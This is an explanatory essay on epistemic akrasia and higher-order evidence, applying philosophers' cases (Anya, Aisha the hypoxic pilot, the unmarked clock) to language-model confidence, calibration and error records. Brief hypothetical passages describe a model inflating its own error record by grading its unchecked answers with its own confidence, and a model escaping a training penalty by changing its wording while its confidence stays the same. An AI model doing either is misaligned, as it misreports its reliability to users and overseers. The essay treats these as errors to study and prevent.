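# Epistemic Akrasia and Evidence of Unreliability in Language Models

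## Confidence, error records and epistemic akrasia

A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing among the likely ones. When it answers a question, those probabilities are one measure of its confidence in the answer. Its error record, meaning how often its earlier answers to similar questions were right or wrong, is separate evidence about whether the new answer is right. The two can conflict. For example, a model may give an answer a probability of 0.95 although a quarter of its earlier answers at that level were wrong. Philosophers have long studied the same conflict in people as a problem of higher-order evidence. One possible response to it is epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while also believing that one's evidence doesn't support it. Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed, but we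 will assume for now that "belief" and "confidence" apply to them as they do to people.

### First-order and higher-order evidence

Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* describes a medical resident, Anya, who concludes from a patient's chart that a certain dose of a drug is right. She then learns that she has been awake for 30 hours, and she knows she has a long history of getting doses wrong when tired. The chart is her first-order evidence, because it bears directly on which dose is right. Her history of tired mistakes is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she has judged, or tends to judge, the first-order evidence.

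Anya's history contains nothing about this patient or this drug. It would count equally against a larger or smaller dose if she had calculated that instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* credits Joshua DiPaolo with the idea that this distinguishes higher-order evidence from ordinary grounds for doubt. An ordinary ground for doubt, such as learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall, removes a reason to think the wall is red but gives no reason for doubt to someone who thinks it isn't red. It also matters whose history it is. Anya's bad nights give a rested colleague who works through the same chart no reason to doubt his own sum, but they do give a nurse who hears only Anya's answer a reason to doubt it. Most people who use a language model are in the nurse's position.

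The line between the two kinds of evidence is less clear than Anya's case suggests. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses himself as the example. The arguments in his current paper are first-order evidence for its thesis, and the flaws he later found in his earlier papers are higher-order evidence. But he finds it hard to say exactly what it means for evidence to bear on a thesis only "indirectly". He proposes instead to speak of one total body of evidence that supports opinions at two levels, about the world and about what one ought to think about the world. The older labels still work well enough for error records, since it is usually clear which facts concern the law or the drug and which concern the one judging.

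### What akrasia requires

A person is epistemically akratic when she believes something while also believing that her evidence does not justify believing it. (*Akrasia* is Greek for acting against one's better judgment.) Agolli (2026) applies nearly the same definition to AI agents in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* Christensen defines akrasia using degrees of confidence. On his definition, an akratic person is highly confident in a claim and also highly confident that being so confident is irrational in her situation. Anya would be akratic in this sense if she stayed sure of the dose while admitting that being so sure was probably irrational. Christensen thinks she would then be plainly irrational, but philosophers disagree about whether akrasia is always irrational.

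Akrasia in Christensen's sense requires both confidence in a claim and high confidence that this confidence is a mistake. Several similar states lack one of the two. Dorst, for example, is confident of his thesis but only suspects that he should not be, so he lacks the second. He calls this attitude modesty.

A low confidence score alone does not establish epistemic akrasia either. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads has exactly the confidence that the evidence supports, and Dorst points out that this person was not overconfident even if the coin lands tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives Socrates as a case of self-doubt without inner conflict. He doubted that he knew what virtue was, and he also lacked confidence in any particular account of it, so the two were consistent. There would have been a conflict if he had been sure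 of one account while doubting that he had any grounds for it.

A model can report a confidence of 0.5, or even 0.1, without judging any of its beliefs to be unjustified. Agolli makes this point about AI agents, along with the point that an agent can report a reviewer's criticism of its work without accepting it. A model that writes "I got 30 of my last 100 legal questions wrong" is reporting its record, while one that writes "My evidence does not justify the confidence I have in this answer" is judging a belief. The model is akratic only if it makes the second kind of judgment and its confidence stays the same.

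### Three ways to read a model's confidence

We usually find out how confident a person is by asking. We can ask a model too, but there are two other ways to estimate its confidence, and the three methods can give quite different numbers for the same answer.

Token confidence is the probability that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces the answer one token at a time, and each token has a probability given the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For example, three tokens at 0.9 each have a product of 0.73 and a geometric mean of 0.9.

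Token confidence measures the probability of a string of words after a particular prompt, so it means little unless one knows the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected five open models' answers to questions from four datasets, then changed only the text before each answer. The answers had a mean token confidence of 0.149 directly after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The answers' ranking by confidence also changed, so no simple rescaling would convert one set of numbers into the other.

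Another source of internal confidence is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes at each token. The classifier, usually called a probe, predicts from one of these lists whether the answer will be right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They fitted a logistic regression to the internal state at the last token before the answer, using 10,000 trivia questions with known answers. The regression multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The probe's weights are learned from graded answers, so it already has a kind of error record built into it. Token confidence and a probe's output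 both count as internal confidence because neither depends on what the model writes about itself.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports, in words or numbers, when asked. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguished early on between probabilities computed from tokens and "verbalized" ones such as "61%" or "medium confidence". Kim and Kang obtained stated confidences by asking each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

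A model can also signal doubt without being asked by hedging, which means wording an answer as uncertain ("this may well be wrong, but..."). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat hedges and refusals as a confidence signal separate from both token probabilities and stated numbers. They also note that users see only the generated text. In practice, people therefore rely on hedges and stated confidence, however accurate the model's internal confidence is.

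### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two different respects in which a confidence measure can be good. It is the agreement between confidence and how often answers are right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. The calibration curve shows how often answers at each confidence level are right. The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

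Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

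A model can have either property without the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence doesn't help find the 30 mistakes among 100 answers. Conversely, suppose a model gives 0.99 to each of its 70 right answers and 0.95 to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but its average confidence is about 0.98 while only 70% of its answers are right, and every answer given 0.95 is wrong. A user could catch every mistake by rejecting answers below 0.99, but would first need the error record to choose that threshold.

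Real measurements show less extreme versions of this. Sarfati and colleagues studied a model trained to forecast news events and compared a probe with the model's stated confidence. The two discriminated about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but the probe was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. Xi and colleagues found a wider calibration gap on factual questions, where their probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. They also cite *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which evaluated 80 models and found that how a model ranks on calibration is nearly unrelated to how it ranks on discrimination.

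Calibration is also the easier of the two to achieve. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that using the overall accuracy on a dataset as the confidence for every answer in it can bring ECE close to zero. ECE can therefore be low even when confidence does not depend on the particular question at all.

### A legal question at 0.95

Suppose someone asks a model whether a clause in an employment contract is enforceable. The model answers yes, with a token confidence of 0.95. Of its last 100 answers to legal questions, 70 were right. It gave 40 of those answers with the same token confidence, and 30 of the 40 were right. These numbers are invented.

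The first-order evidence here is the wording of the clause, along with whatever the model picked up about contract law in training. The error record is higher-order evidence. Together they yield three candidates for the confidence that the model should have in its answer:

| Candidate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | The token confidence, with no correction for the record |
| 0.75 | The 30 right answers among the 40 given at 0.95 |
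| 0.70 | The 70 right answers among all 100 |

On this record, the model is overconfident by 0.20 at a token confidence of 0.95, since 75% of those answers are right. Its token confidence still discriminates a little between right and wrong answers, because 40 of the 60 answers it gave at other levels are right, or 67%. A real record of 100 answers would be too short to establish that difference, which chance could easily produce, so the example assumes that these shares are the true long-run rates.

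*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tests. The same models were underconfident on easy tests, so an error record can also be a reason to raise one's confidence. In law, models commit to answers too readily. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions and asked them to pick out the holding (the legal ruling) for which the court had cited an earlier case. In 1,670 items, he replaced the right holding with a wrong one, which made "none of these" the correct choice. The six text-generating models in the test still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

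How confident the model should be in its answer on the contract clause, whether 0.95, 0.75, 0.70 or something else, is a separate question from whether it is akratic. The model is akratic if it stays at 0.95 while judging that its evidence does not justify 0.95. It is not akratic if it drops to 0.75 because of the error record, or if it dismisses the record and stays at 0.95, although in the latter case it may well be making a mistake.

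The other is what the model should say. Training can change how a model describes its confidence without changing its token confidence to match. Suppose the token confidence remains 0.95 and the model writes, "I am about 70% sure that the clause is enforceable." We can't tell from this sentence alone whether the model is deferring to its error record or has learned to attach "about 70%" to every legal answer, including the ones it has excellent reason to be sure of.

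## The pilot at risk of hypoxia and whether belief should yield to doubt

A pilot, Aisha, is flying a small unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support one answer to degree 0.99, but she has to do some calculations to find out which. She concludes that she has enough fuel, which is what the evidence supports. Then she checks her altitude and realizes that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude reach the right conclusion only 50% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case, which has several earlier versions, to ask how confident she should now be that she has enough fuel.

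Unlike ordinary undercutting evidence, such as the red lamp shining on a wall, the warning casts doubt on Aisha's past reasoning. Someone who learns about the lamp can still say that she responded sensibly to what she saw, and that it was reasonable to think the wall was red before she knew. Aisha cannot say the same about her belief if she takes the warning seriously. The warning suggests that her belief was never justified, which Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, calls the retrospective side of higher-order evidence. Yet the gauge readings have not changed, and Aisha's oxygen supply does not affect how much fuel is in the tank, so it is hard to say why the warning should change her mind about the fuel at all.

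Philosophers disagree about two things here, namely what Aisha should think about the fuel and what she should think about her own confidence.

| View | Confidence that there is enough fuel | Opinion of a confidence of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat | Falls to about 0.5 | It may well be unjustified |
| Level-splitting | Stays at 0.99 | It may well be unjustified |
| Steadfast | Stays at 0.99 | It is justified |
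| Dilemma or two-norm | Any choice breaks some requirement | Depends on the version |

Aisha's 0.99 is the degree to which her evidence really supports the conclusion. The 0.95 in the contract example is only the model's token confidence, which may not match what the evidence supports. To compare the two cases, we can suppose that the wording of the clause and the law do support "yes" to degree 0.95, although the model can't be sure it has read them correctly.

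### Lowering confidence

Christensen, Adam Elga and Sophie Horowitz think that evidence like Aisha's can require a person to become less confident. They call this higher-order defeat. On their view, the evidence that she may have reasoned badly takes away her justification for the conclusion, even though she reasoned well. One argument for this is that if she stayed 0.99 confident, she would have good reason to head out over the Pacific, which seems reckless when she has just learned that pilots in her position are wrong half the time.

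Aisha might argue that the gauges support "enough fuel", that this is the answer she reached, and that the altitude therefore can't have affected her. But a hypoxic pilot who had got the calculation wrong could give the same argument just as confidently. To rule it out, many defenders of defeat adopt a principle called Independence, under which people set a piece of reasoning aside when they judge how far to trust it. Under Elga's version, which he wrote for disagreements between people, Aisha would go by how likely she was to be right before she thought the question through, given the circumstances, which is 50%.

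A calculation also supports lowering confidence. Suppose that 100 pilots at this altitude each reach a conclusion with a confidence of 0.99, and that 50 of them are right. We can score each pilot by the squared gap between her confidence and the truth, counting a true conclusion as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. If all the pilots stay at 0.99, their average score is 0.49. If they all drop to 0.5, it is 0.25. But the 50 pilots who were right, including Aisha, become less accurate. Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out that for someone who reasons perfectly, heeding higher-order evidence predictably leads away from the truth.

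Independence also means ignoring good evidence. Suppose the gauge readings entail that Aisha has enough fuel. Learning her altitude adds to this evidence without removing any of it, so her total evidence still entails that she has enough. If rationality requires her both to believe what her evidence entails and to suspend judgment after the warning, she cannot meet both requirements. Thomas Kelly objects that defeat makes rationality too easy, because someone could botch the calculation, hear the warning, move to 0.5 confidence and count as fully rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen replies that someone who calculated correctly before moving to 0.5 is still more rational, because she did every step properly.

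In the contract example, a defender of defeat would say that the model should lower its confidence from 0.95, but how far depends on what it has to set aside. If it has to set aside only the wording of the clause and its reading of the law, it can still use the fact that it reached 0.95, and it should move to 0.75. If it also has to set aside the 0.95, because the reasoning in doubt produced it, the model is left with its overall rate of 0.70. Elga lets a person take into account how absurd she finds the other person's answer, which suggests that he would let the model use the 0.95.

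### Lasonen-Aarnio's regress argument

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no satisfactory set of rules could make defeat work in every case. She assumes, as many epistemologists do, that a justified belief normally comes from following correct rules, such as the rule for inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p*, then *q*". Suppose Aisha followed correct rules when she worked out her fuel. Those rules still apply after the warning, because the readings and the arithmetic haven't changed. If her belief is now unjustified, then justification must also require that she have no evidence that she has gone wrong. But these two conditions can conflict. Under the rules of arithmetic, she should believe that she has enough fuel, while under a rule about warnings, she should suspend judgment.

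One way to remove the conflict is to add an exception to the original rule, so that Aisha should believe the result of her calculation unless she has evidence that she is calculating badly. But she could then get evidence that she is applying this new rule badly, perhaps because hypoxia also makes pilots misjudge when the exception applies. Another exception for that case would have the same weakness, as would any added after it.

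Perhaps, then, a single enormous rule gives the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this an Über-rule. She imagines someone looking at a chart of it when a trustworthy oracle says that the chart is wrong about that person's current situation. If the rule stands anyway, higher-order evidence can't defeat it. Otherwise the chart has to give a different answer for that situation or leave it blank. She grants that someone could in principle construct such a chart, but she doubts that it could guide anybody, since no finite set of informative generalizations would express it.

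The remaining option is to rank the rules, so that the rule about warnings overrides the rules of arithmetic when they conflict. But the ranking is itself a rule, and Aisha could get evidence that it is mistaken or that she is misapplying it. If that evidence counts, she needs a higher rule to decide between rankings, then another above that, and so on forever. If it doesn't count, no evidence can defeat the ranking, and one can ask why the rules of arithmetic couldn't have had the same immunity in the first place.

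Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that we should stop assuming that evidence of a flaw in a belief always requires a person to revise it. In her view, it can be rational to hold a belief despite strong evidence that holding it is irrational.

She doesn't claim to have refuted the alternatives, and Darren Bradley has since defended the Über-rule. Her argument also targets defeat without limits. Someone could accept it and still think that Aisha should lower her confidence, because her warning is about arithmetic at high altitude and casts no doubt on the rule that she should heed such warnings. Stopping the series of rules there isn't arbitrary, since pilots' calculations at this altitude are known to fail half the time. Similarly, the model's error record counts right and wrong legal answers but doesn't measure how well the model responds to error records. The worry about guidance is also weaker for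 a language model, because its answers already come from a function with a vast number of learned weights, which nobody can restate as a short list of rules.

A related objection is that the principle of defeat can undermine itself. If a man who accepts it meets equally able philosophers who reject it, the principle requires him to doubt it. Elga exempts such principles from defeat. Christensen replies that the principle still applies to someone who rationally doubts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Christensen's reply means accepting that akrasia is sometimes rational, because the man will follow the principle and end up with beliefs whose rationality he doubts.

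### Splitting the levels

Allen Coates, Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson and Timothy Williamson accept more akrasia than that. On their level-splitting view, Aisha should keep her 0.99 confidence about the fuel and also think that her evidence may well not support that confidence. This view is attractive because she no longer has to ignore any evidence. She uses the gauges to form an opinion about the fuel and her altitude to form an opinion about her reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio denies that these opinions conflict. Even if Aisha should believe that her confidence is a mistake, it doesn't follow that she should give it up.

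In *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that evidence about what one's evidence supports can bear on the original question and sometimes defeats a belief. She claims only that a person's total evidence can sometimes support a conclusion while also supporting the false view that it doesn't.

On a level-splitting view, the model in the contract example could keep its confidence at 0.95 while judging that this is more than its evidence justifies. Three quarters of the answers at this confidence level are right, so the error record doesn't support the stronger judgment that the evidence fails to support "yes" at all. But suppose a reviewer also told the model that, in most of its contract answers, the law it relied on did not support its conclusion. The model might then say, "The clause is enforceable, and my evidence probably does not support that."

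This pair of attitudes seems hard for the model to act on. Tal, in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*, adapts Horowitz's example of a detective who correctly concludes from the evidence that a suspect is guilty, then gets misleading information that the evidence points to his innocence. If she believes both that he is guilty and that her evidence points to his innocence, she has to conclude that the evidence is misleading, yet she orders an arrest based on it. A model that advised an employer to enforce the clause would be in the same position.

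Or suppose the model can pay a lawyer to check its answer. The check costs 10 and an uncaught mistake costs 100. At 0.95 confidence, the expected cost of a mistake is 5, so the check isn't worth buying. At 0.75, the expected cost is 25, so the check is worth buying. A model that stays at 0.95 and acts on that number will skip the check despite its low opinion of its evidence. If that opinion leads it to buy the check, the model is acting as if its confidence in the answer were lower than 0.95.

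Horowitz's bootstrapping argument shows how the attitudes could produce a false record of success. Suppose Aisha is in the same situation on ten flights, and each time she calculates, reaches a conclusion and stays 99% confident in it. Afterward, she remembers all ten conclusions and, if they are independent, can be about 90% confident that she was right every time. A pilot with a 50% chance of being right on each flight would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right on all ten. Aisha infers that altitude doesn't affect her reasoning, although she hasn't measured the fuel or asked anyone else to check her work.

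This reasoning is absurd, but it uses only her memory, some arithmetic and the confidence that level-splitters say she should have. A level-splitter can reject the inference, but then has to explain why Aisha may rely on each conclusion when flying yet may not use it as evidence about her own record. The defeat view avoids this problem. Aisha's confidence in each conclusion is 0.5, so she expects to have been right about five times out of ten, which is what she already believed about pilots at that altitude.

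A language model could make the same mistake with its error record. The model in the contract example got 30 of 40 answers right at a token confidence of 0.95. Suppose it answers 100 more legal questions at 0.95, nobody checks the answers, and someone asks it to update its record. If it relies on its own confidence, it will count 95 of the new answers as right, which brings the record to 125 out of 140, or 89%. After 1,000 unchecked answers, the record would be 980 out of 1,040, or 94%, and would seem to confirm the 0.95. A model that had lowered its confidence to 0.75 would count 75 of the first 100 new answers as right, and its record would stay at 75%, with 105 out of 140.

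Any overconfident model could inflate its record in this way, whether or not it had beliefs about its evidence. Level-splitting is open to objection because it seems to permit this even when the model has accurate information about how often it has been wrong. A developer can prevent the error by counting only answers graded independently of the model.

### Dismissing the warning

A steadfast theorist would let Aisha remain at 0.99 and tell her to keep believing that her evidence supports this, so that she avoids akrasia. Michael Titelbaum argues for a view of this kind from the premise that akrasia is irrational. If nobody can rationally hold a belief while judging it irrational, then nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. In his words, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". To explain why, he proposes that reflection alone gives everyone justification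 to believe the truth about what their situation requires, and that no experience can take that justification away. Declan Smithies holds that an ideally rational person would be certain of such truths, but he thinks that an ordinary person like Aisha can't reach that ideal and that an akratic state is the best she can manage.

Christensen replies that even a perfect reasoner has to think about herself as well as about logic. Whether her mind is working properly is a fact about the world that she can't establish by pure reflection, so she can get misleading evidence that it isn't. If she does, she shouldn't fully trust her conclusions, even when they are truths of logic.

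Tal defends the steadfast view with a different argument. Suppose someone tells Aisha that her belief is irrational. If the belief is rational, the information is misleading. If it is irrational, her original evidence already required her to change it, so the information doesn't change what she ought to believe. She can't tell which case she is in, but she knows that the information is either misleading or superfluous. Tal concludes that she shouldn't revise her belief because of it.

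Tal compares the pilot to a traveler who has a duty to reach Rome and already has directions she knows to be accurate and easy to follow. Someone offers her another set, which will either get her there faster or send her somewhere at random. She ought to keep the directions she has. Tal admits that heeding a warning can be a sensible way to reach the belief that the evidence supports. But so can a good night's sleep, and rationality doesn't require anyone to sleep well. He also imagines a man called Watson, who is so bad at weighing evidence that he is slightly more likely to reach the rational belief by following a hunch. Tal thinks it would still be irrational for Watson to believe something on a hunch.

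The comparison with the traveler is unconvincing because she knows that she can follow her directions. Aisha's gauges are accurate too, but the warning is about whether she has followed them correctly. Tal acknowledges this difference and replies that what rationality requires of us doesn't depend on whether we can work it out. That is a defensible use of the word "rational", but it leaves open what Aisha should do about the fuel. If it is prudent for her to heed the warning, as Tal allows, then his disagreement with defenders of defeat is partly about which standard should be called rationality.

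We assumed that the law supports 0.95 confidence in the answer about the contract clause, so a steadfast theorist would recommend 0.95. If the law supported only 0.75, the model should have been at 0.75 before anyone looked at its record. The record doesn't change the recommendation in either case. But if the evidence had supported 0.95 in all 40 of the earlier answers at that level, about 38 should have been right, and only 30 were, so the confidence was probably too high in many of those cases. A steadfast theorist would advise the model to keep 0.95 where the evidence supports it and lower it elsewhere, but the model can't tell which cases are which from its token confidence and its record.

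### When requirements conflict

Perhaps no response to the warning is entirely satisfactory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen thinks Aisha faces an epistemic dilemma, in which she is required both to follow her original evidence and to heed the warning. She can't do both, but he thinks lowering her confidence is the best she can do. Lasonen-Aarnio's regress argument also bears on this view, because something has to make one violation less serious than the other, and that seems to need a ranking of the requirements.

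Alex Worsnip instead separates two standards, responding to evidence and being coherent. If Aisha holds both attitudes that level-splitters recommend, she believes everything her evidence supports but is incoherent. Bringing the two into line would make her coherent, but she would have to give up something her evidence supports. Lasonen-Aarnio finds this result surprising, since following the evidence normally guarantees coherence. For example, a person's evidence never supports two contradictory claims. Other two-norm views contrast ideal thinkers with fallible ones or, in Schoenfield's case, plans that are good to follow with plans that are good to make.

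Worsnip's coherence requirement bans a combination of attitudes without specifying which one to drop. Grajner and Schmidt's *Defending the Enkratic Requirement* formulates it as a ban on believing *p* on the basis of some evidence while also believing that this evidence does not support *p*. Aisha could comply by becoming less confident about the fuel, or by deciding that altitude doesn't affect her.

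The ban yields an instruction only when combined with a claim about one of the attitudes. Suppose that Aisha's altitude requires her to believe that a confidence of 0.99 is irrational, and that she must not combine this belief with that confidence. As Lasonen-Aarnio notes, the standard logic of "ought" then implies that she must not have a confidence of 0.99. A steadfast theorist can accept the ban and deny that Aisha's altitude requires any such belief.

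This matters for training. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for being 0.95 confident while judging that its evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. The model could avoid the penalty by lowering its confidence to 0.75 or by no longer criticizing its evidence. The penalty doesn't favor the first change over the second, and the second might be only a change in wording.

Grajner and Schmidt also argue that an akratic person contradicts herself. They think a justified believer must appreciate how her evidence supports her conclusion, not just have good evidence and happen to believe the right thing. They borrow John Turri's example of an unjustified believer who knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. He concludes that the Spurs will win, but only because he infers things at random from what he already believes. Grajner and Schmidt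 think that someone who does appreciate how her evidence supports her conclusion believes, at least in the background, that the evidence supports it. If she also believes that it doesn't, she has two contradictory beliefs about her evidence.

The argument assumes that someone who appreciates their evidence also has a belief about what it supports. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks we usually respond to evidence without forming such beliefs. The assumption is even more doubtful for a language model, which can give an answer a high probability without representing that its evidence supports that answer.

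### What is wrong with an akratic believer

Level-splitters still have to explain why akrasia looks so bad if it is sometimes rational. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that we judge people by their dispositions as well as by whether they get things right on a particular occasion. She describes a lifeguard who is fooled by a very realistic illusion of someone drowning and stays in his chair. Nobody is in the water, so he had no real reason to jump in. But he is a bad lifeguard, because someone who stays put when he believes a swimmer is drowning will also stay put when a swimmer really is drowning.

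Aisha is in a similar position if she remains at 0.99 while believing that her evidence doesn't support it. That belief is false, so she does well to ignore it this time. But when such a belief is true, it is a conclusive and obvious reason to change one's mind. Even when it is hard to see what a complicated set of readings supports, it is easy to see that one should give up a conclusion they don't support. A person who ignores such beliefs will often ignore good reasons.

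Lasonen-Aarnio says that no human being can be disposed to ignore only the misleading warnings. People can learn to distrust an unreliable source, but when they have good evidence for a false warning, it affects them as a true one would. To respond differently, they would have to detect the truth in some way that didn't depend on their evidence. She accepts that heeding the warning has a drawback too, because Aisha would then fail to respond to what her gauges support. In her view, people in some situations can't follow their evidence without showing a bad disposition. Christensen doubts that her criticism applies to every case of akrasia, and Agolli has replied to it in connection with AI agents.

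A language model also can rely only on its evidence. In the contract example, a policy of ignoring the error record keeps all 40 answers at 0.95, including the 10 wrong ones, while a policy of heeding it lowers confidence in all 40, including the 30 right ones. A probe that could pick out some of the wrong answers would let the model do better than either policy by giving it more evidence, as binoculars would for the lifeguard. The model would still receive some misleading warnings.

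In one of Lasonen-Aarnio's examples, Al has excellent evidence that he will pass an exam, and he believes that he will. A fortune teller tells him that one of his important beliefs is irrational, and he decides that it must be his belief about the exam. But he keeps this thought from influencing anything else he thinks or does. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that Al believes his exam belief is irrational, because part of believing something is treating it as a reason. Suppose that a model writes, "My evidence probably does not support this answer." It then advises the employer to enforce the clause, turns down the lawyer's check and goes on to the next contract question with its confidence unchanged. By her standard, it is doubtful that the model believes what it wrote, and without that belief it wouldn't be akratic.

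## The unmarked clock and the case for rational akrasia

Some philosophers who think Aisha should lower her confidence also think akrasia can be rational in unusual cases. Their main example is from Williamson (2014). Chloe is looking at a clock with no numbers or marks and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past, but her eyesight isn't good enough to rule out 19 or 21. Suppose she should therefore be 0.5 confident that the hand is at 20, and 0.25 confident in each of 19 and 21. The same pattern holds wherever the hand is, so if it were at 19, she should be 0.5 confident in 19 and 0.25 confident in each of 18 and 20. Chloe isn't tired or short of oxygen, she knows all this about her eyesight, and her confidence is exactly what it should be.

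Now she asks herself how confident she ought to be that the hand is at 20.

| Where the hand might be | Chloe's confidence that it is there | The right confidence in 20 if it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Her estimate of the right confidence is the average of the last column, weighted by the middle one, which is 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.375. Her actual confidence is 0.5. She can tell that 0.5 is certainly not too low and has an even chance of being too high. Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, calls this kind of mismatch moderately akratic.

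Lowering her confidence doesn't help. If Chloe adjusted her confidence in every position to match her estimates, her confidence in 20 would fall to 0.375, but her new estimate for 20 would then be about 0.31. If she kept adjusting, she would end up with a confidence of 1/60 in each of the 60 positions, as if she had never looked at the clock.

### Rational Reflection

Chloe's attitudes look wrong because of a plausible principle that Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, states as follows:

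Cr(A | Pr(A) = *n*) = *n*

Here Cr is a person's actual confidence, Pr is the confidence that would be most rational in her situation, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". For example, supposing that the rational confidence in rain is 0.9, her confidence in rain should be 0.9. If she isn't sure what the rational confidence is, the principle implies that hers should be a weighted average of the possibilities. If she thinks 0.7 and 0.9 are equally likely, her confidence should be 0.8.

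Christensen supports the principle with the example of a bettor who has studied a lot of racing data and is 0.4 confident that a horse will finish in the money. A trusted oracle tells him that the data support 0.7, so he should move to about 0.7. If the oracle says only that the data support at least 0.4, he should still raise his confidence somewhat, even if 0.4 was exactly right, because he has learned that any mistake he made was an underestimate. Doubt has no such effect when it gives no reason to move in one direction rather than the other. Ava is 0.7 confident that a Democrat will be the next US president and doubts that 0.7 is exactly what her evidence supports, but she has no more reason to raise her confidence than to lower it. Brayden, a Republican with the same confidence, learns that he nearly always overestimates the chance of unpleasant outcomes, so he should lower his.

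Chloe seems to be in Brayden's position, but applying Rational Reflection to her gives absurd results. If she supposes that the right confidence in 20 is 0.5, she should be certain that the hand is at 20, because 0.5 is the right confidence only when it is there, but the principle gives 0.5. If she supposes that the right confidence is 0.25, the hand must be at 19 or 21, so her confidence in 20 should be zero, but the principle gives 0.25.

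Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, proves that the conflict extends beyond clocks. For any set of confidences that a person thinks might be the rational one, let A be the claim that it is. Supposing that A is true, she is certain of A, so Rational Reflection requires that set to include certainty in A. Anyone who obeys the principle must therefore be certain that rationality requires her to know exactly how confident to be. But a pilot who has just had a credible warning about her oxygen should not be certain of that.

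### Elga's repair and Dorst's Trust

Elga's solution is to change the principle. He compares the possible sets of rational confidences to a panel of purported experts, only one of whom is the real one. On learning who the real expert is, we shouldn't simply copy that expert's opinions, because the expert may have been unsure of being the expert. We should adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning the same fact. Elga calls this New Rational Reflection:

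Cr(A | Pr is ideal) = Pr(A | Pr is ideal)

If the hand is at 20, the right confidence in 20 is 0.5. Adding the information that this set of confidences is the right one raises that to 1, since the set is right only when the hand is at 20. If the hand is at 19 or 21, the right confidence in 20 is 0.25, and adding the information that the corresponding set is right reduces it to 0. Weighted by Chloe's confidence in each position, her confidence in 20 should therefore be 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, which is what it already is.

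Dorst objects that New Rational Reflection also allows blatant akrasia. He imagines two sycophants, Sybil and Phan, who have the same evidence. Exactly one of them is rational, and each is 0.9 confident that the other one is. If Phan is the rational one, then the rational attitude is to be 0.9 confident that he isn't. Sybil is 0.9 confident that Phan is rational, so she is just as confident that she should be 0.9 confident that he isn't. Her attitudes nevertheless satisfy the principle.

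Dorst's alternative is a principle called Trust, which weakens Rational Reflection in another way. In its simplest form, it requires that, supposing the rational confidence in a claim is *at least* some number, one's own confidence should be at least that number:

P(*q* | P(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*

Sybil fails this test. If the rational confidence that Phan is rational is at least 0.9, Sybil must be the rational one, so confidence that Phan is rational should be zero. Chloe's confidence in 20 passes. If she supposes that the right confidence is at least 0.5, she is certain of 20, and if she supposes that it is at least 0.25, she remains at 0.5. Trust also limits the gap between the two levels. Someone who should be 0.9 confident that she ought to be at least 0.9 confident of something must be at least 0.81 confident of it (0.9 × 0.9).

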